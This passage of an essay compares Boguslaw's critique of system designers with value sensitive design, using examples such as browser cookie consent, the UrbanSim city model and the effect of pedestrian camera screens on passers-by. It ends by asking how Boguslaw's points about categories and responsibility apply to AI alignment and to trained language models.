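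Friedman and colleagues looked for forerunners and named Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who argued in 1953 that people had to take control of their machines and stop worshipping them. They also quoted the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who complained in 1972 that people had handed technology the duty to formulate questions, so that "will it work?" had replaced "is it good?". Boguslaw would have fitted easily beside them, since he too criticised computing from the inside. His absence suggests that Friedman and colleagues did not know his book or did not think they needed it. They do not cite Winner either.

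On autonomy, they cited a 1994 exchange very close to Boguslaw's argument about categories. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman criticised The Coordinator, a program that had office workers label their messages as requests, promises and so on, arguing that the labels were a way to discipline the people who had to use them. Terry Winograd, one of the program's designers, replied that large organisations cannot coordinate their work without some shared categories. The title of Suchman's article, "Do Categories Have Politics?", clearly plays on Winner's. By the 1990s, then, someone arguing that a list of codes is a form of power could start from Winner without having heard of Boguslaw.

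### A method for choosing

Value sensitive design, the method that Friedman and colleagues described, combines three kinds of investigation. In a conceptual investigation, designers work out whom a system will affect, which values are at stake and how to weigh them when they conflict. In an empirical investigation, they study the people concerned through interviews, surveys, experiments or observation. In a technical investigation, they examine how an existing technology helps or hinders a value, or build new technology to support it. They repeat all three investigations, revising each based on the others.

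In an early project, researchers studied how web browsers handled cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a returning visitor. They defined informed consent, then compared five years of browsers against that definition. Newer versions offered more choices, but browsers in 1999 still accepted every cookie by default without telling the user, as they had in 1995. The researchers built a sidebar for the Mozilla browser that listed each cookie as it arrived. While testing their designs, they realised that people who are constantly asked for consent stop reading the requests and agree automatically, so they added "minimal distraction" to their definition. Boguslaw concentrated on the options that a designer takes away, whereas the researchers found that a designer can also weaken people's control by asking them to decide too often.

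#### Whether to count people who walk

UrbanSim, a computer model of how a city grows, is a good comparison with Boguslaw's work, though the resemblance is only between ideas. Planners enter a package of policies, such as a new freeway or a limit on building at the city's edge, and the model predicts land use, traffic and pollution for twenty years or more. Its designers had to decide whether to include walking trips, which are short and would therefore require a much finer map than car trips.

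In its conceptual work, the team had committed itself to fairness, accountability and democracy. Other values, from walkable neighbourhoods to property rights, were held by the people who would debate the city's future, and the team did not want the model to favour any side. Empirical research on how people think about their surroundings helped the team choose which results to display. Fairness and democracy were both reasons to include walking, because a model that covers only cars favours drivers and cannot be used to answer a question that matters to many residents. In its technical work, the team also kept the results in a separate database so that programmers could add new measures without rewriting the model.

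An analysis based on Boguslaw's approach would start with the distinctions the model cannot make. If it leaves out trips on foot, the council's figures will not show that a freeway has stopped residents from walking to their shops. Like the old man's fall, which the dispatcher recorded as "other", their loss has no category of its own. Boguslaw would then ask who had drawn up the list of trips and whether the residents had any say in it.

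Both approaches treat the choice of categories as a decision about people's lives. Value sensitive design is more practical because it gives a team steps to follow, which Boguslaw never did. But it leaves the team in charge. Researchers chose the three values that were not open to argument, and they chose the measures that everyone else could pick from. Those measures suit some values better than others. The model can easily calculate how many acres of countryside a plan would cover, but it is hard to see what it could measure for someone who wants minimal government intervention, a value on the team's own list.

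The team published the program, the bug reports and its plans so that outsiders could check its work. It also ran the model from 1980 to 1994, starting with 1980 data for Eugene and Springfield in Oregon, and compared the predicted locations of jobs with the real ones. The correlation was 0.917, but most jobs probably stayed roughly where they were, so the 1980 map might have scored well too. A model can also predict the location of jobs accurately while leaving out things that residents care about more.

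#### People who never touch the system

Friedman and colleagues also distinguished direct stakeholders, who use a system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but are affected by it. In the ambulance centre, a dispatcher is a direct stakeholder and the man on the floor is an indirect one. In another project, researchers put large screens in offices to show a live view of a public plaza, and soon realized that the people crossing the plaza had not agreed to be shown. The researchers surveyed 750 of these people and interviewed 30. More women than men worried about their privacy, whether the viewer was in the same city or in Tokyo.

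Surveying people partly addresses Boguslaw's complaint that designers and their customers settled everything among themselves. But it gives people much less than a share in the decision, since the researchers choose the questions and decide what to do about the answers.

Later critics have pressed this point. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* lists three common objections to value sensitive design: its practitioners obscure their own role and so claim unearned moral authority, they assume that whatever stakeholders value is worth valuing, and they cannot justify the trade-offs they make. *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* likewise faults the method for poorly distinguishing defensible values from mere preferences.

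Boguslaw could have raised the objection about moral authority himself, because a designer who consults widely still does the designing. This objection is also in tension with the one about preferences. If residents want a camera on every corner, designers who refuse on ethical grounds are claiming the moral authority that the critics say they lack. An ethical theory would give the designers reasons for refusing, but somebody would have to choose the theory. Boguslaw's interest in who decides is useful here because that question remains even when the designers' ethics improve.

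### Historians since 1990

It is unclear whether historians of computing or scholars in science and technology studies have used *The New Utopians* since 1990. Histories of SAGE, the System Development Corporation or RAND are most likely to cite it, since Boguslaw was a trained sociologist describing an industry from inside it. A repository at the University of Porto added a catalogue record for the book in February 2024. The record shows that a librarian or researcher thought the book worth listing nearly sixty years after its publication, but not what anyone thought of its content.

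### AI and the word "we"

By the 2020s, designers were also applying value sensitive design to AI. *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice* describes the method as translating core values into standards and then into design requirements. This is harder with a large language model, because its developers train it on examples rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims and respect the values that people intend.

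Nobody writing on alignment or AI governance between 2023 and 2026 appears to have discussed *The New Utopians*, though a passing mention would be easy to miss, especially in newsletters such as Raginsky's *The Art of the Realizable*, which covers the philosophy of engineering. Several writers have, however, taken up questions close to Boguslaw's.

Dai comes nearest to Boguslaw's argument in *The Artificiality of Alignment*. According to the blog post *AIs and alignment with human values*, she took the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of alignment, which refers to the AI systems that "we" build, and asked who "we" are. In practice a handful of companies train the most capable models, so an AI system could be perfectly aligned with its builders' aims and still serve other people badly. Boguslaw made the same objection to systems that manufacturers, programmers and their customers specified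 among themselves. The close resemblance is not evidence that Dai had read him, because the question is an obvious one to ask about any powerful technology.

Visions of a whole future society have also returned to the discussion. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares manifestos from three camps: people who fear that advanced AI could destroy humanity, accelerationists who want to develop it faster, and critics who focus on present harms. The study examines how each camp's picture of the future affects what it wants governments to do. Unlike these camps, the designers Boguslaw described published no manifestos. It is unclear whether the study cites him.

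In *Artificial Utopia*, Oswald (2025) proposes using computer simulations and artificial agents to explore utopias, and hopes this will help make politics and the economy more democratic. This aim is much more humane than the efficiency that Boguslaw accused system designers of pursuing. But whoever programs the simulated citizens decides which preferences they can have, and real citizens may have different ones.

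#### What would carry over to a trained model

Boguslaw wrote about systems whose designers specified the categories and responses in advance, so only part of his critique applies to a model that learns its behaviour from data. Suppose a language model replaces an ambulance centre's console, which had eight codes for emergencies. A caller can describe an old man's fall in ordinary words, and the model does not have to assign it one of the codes. If the model responds sensibly, the problem of fitting the fall to a code disappears.

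The model can still act only through tools engineers have connected to it. If those tools offer only the old console's three responses, the model cannot phone the neighbour with the key, even if it identifies that as the best solution. Somebody still chooses what to count in the monthly report. Boguslaw's argument applies almost unchanged on both points.

Boguslaw's account of responsibility fits this case less well. An angry citizen could in principle trace the order of the old codes to a meeting. If the language model tends to treat falls as trivial, the cause might be the text it learned from, the people who rated its answers during training, or the centre's instructions, and its developers may not know which. They have less control over the man's three-hour wait than Boguslaw's designer had. They and the city are still responsible for testing the model and deciding to use it.

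*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) treats large models mainly as a way for people to draw on information that others have accumulated, like writing, print and bureaucracy. On that view, some of the model's assumptions about old people who fall come from many writers who did not know they were helping to design an ambulance service. The developers can train the model to drop an assumption once they know about it, but dispatchers and callers are the people most likely to notice it.
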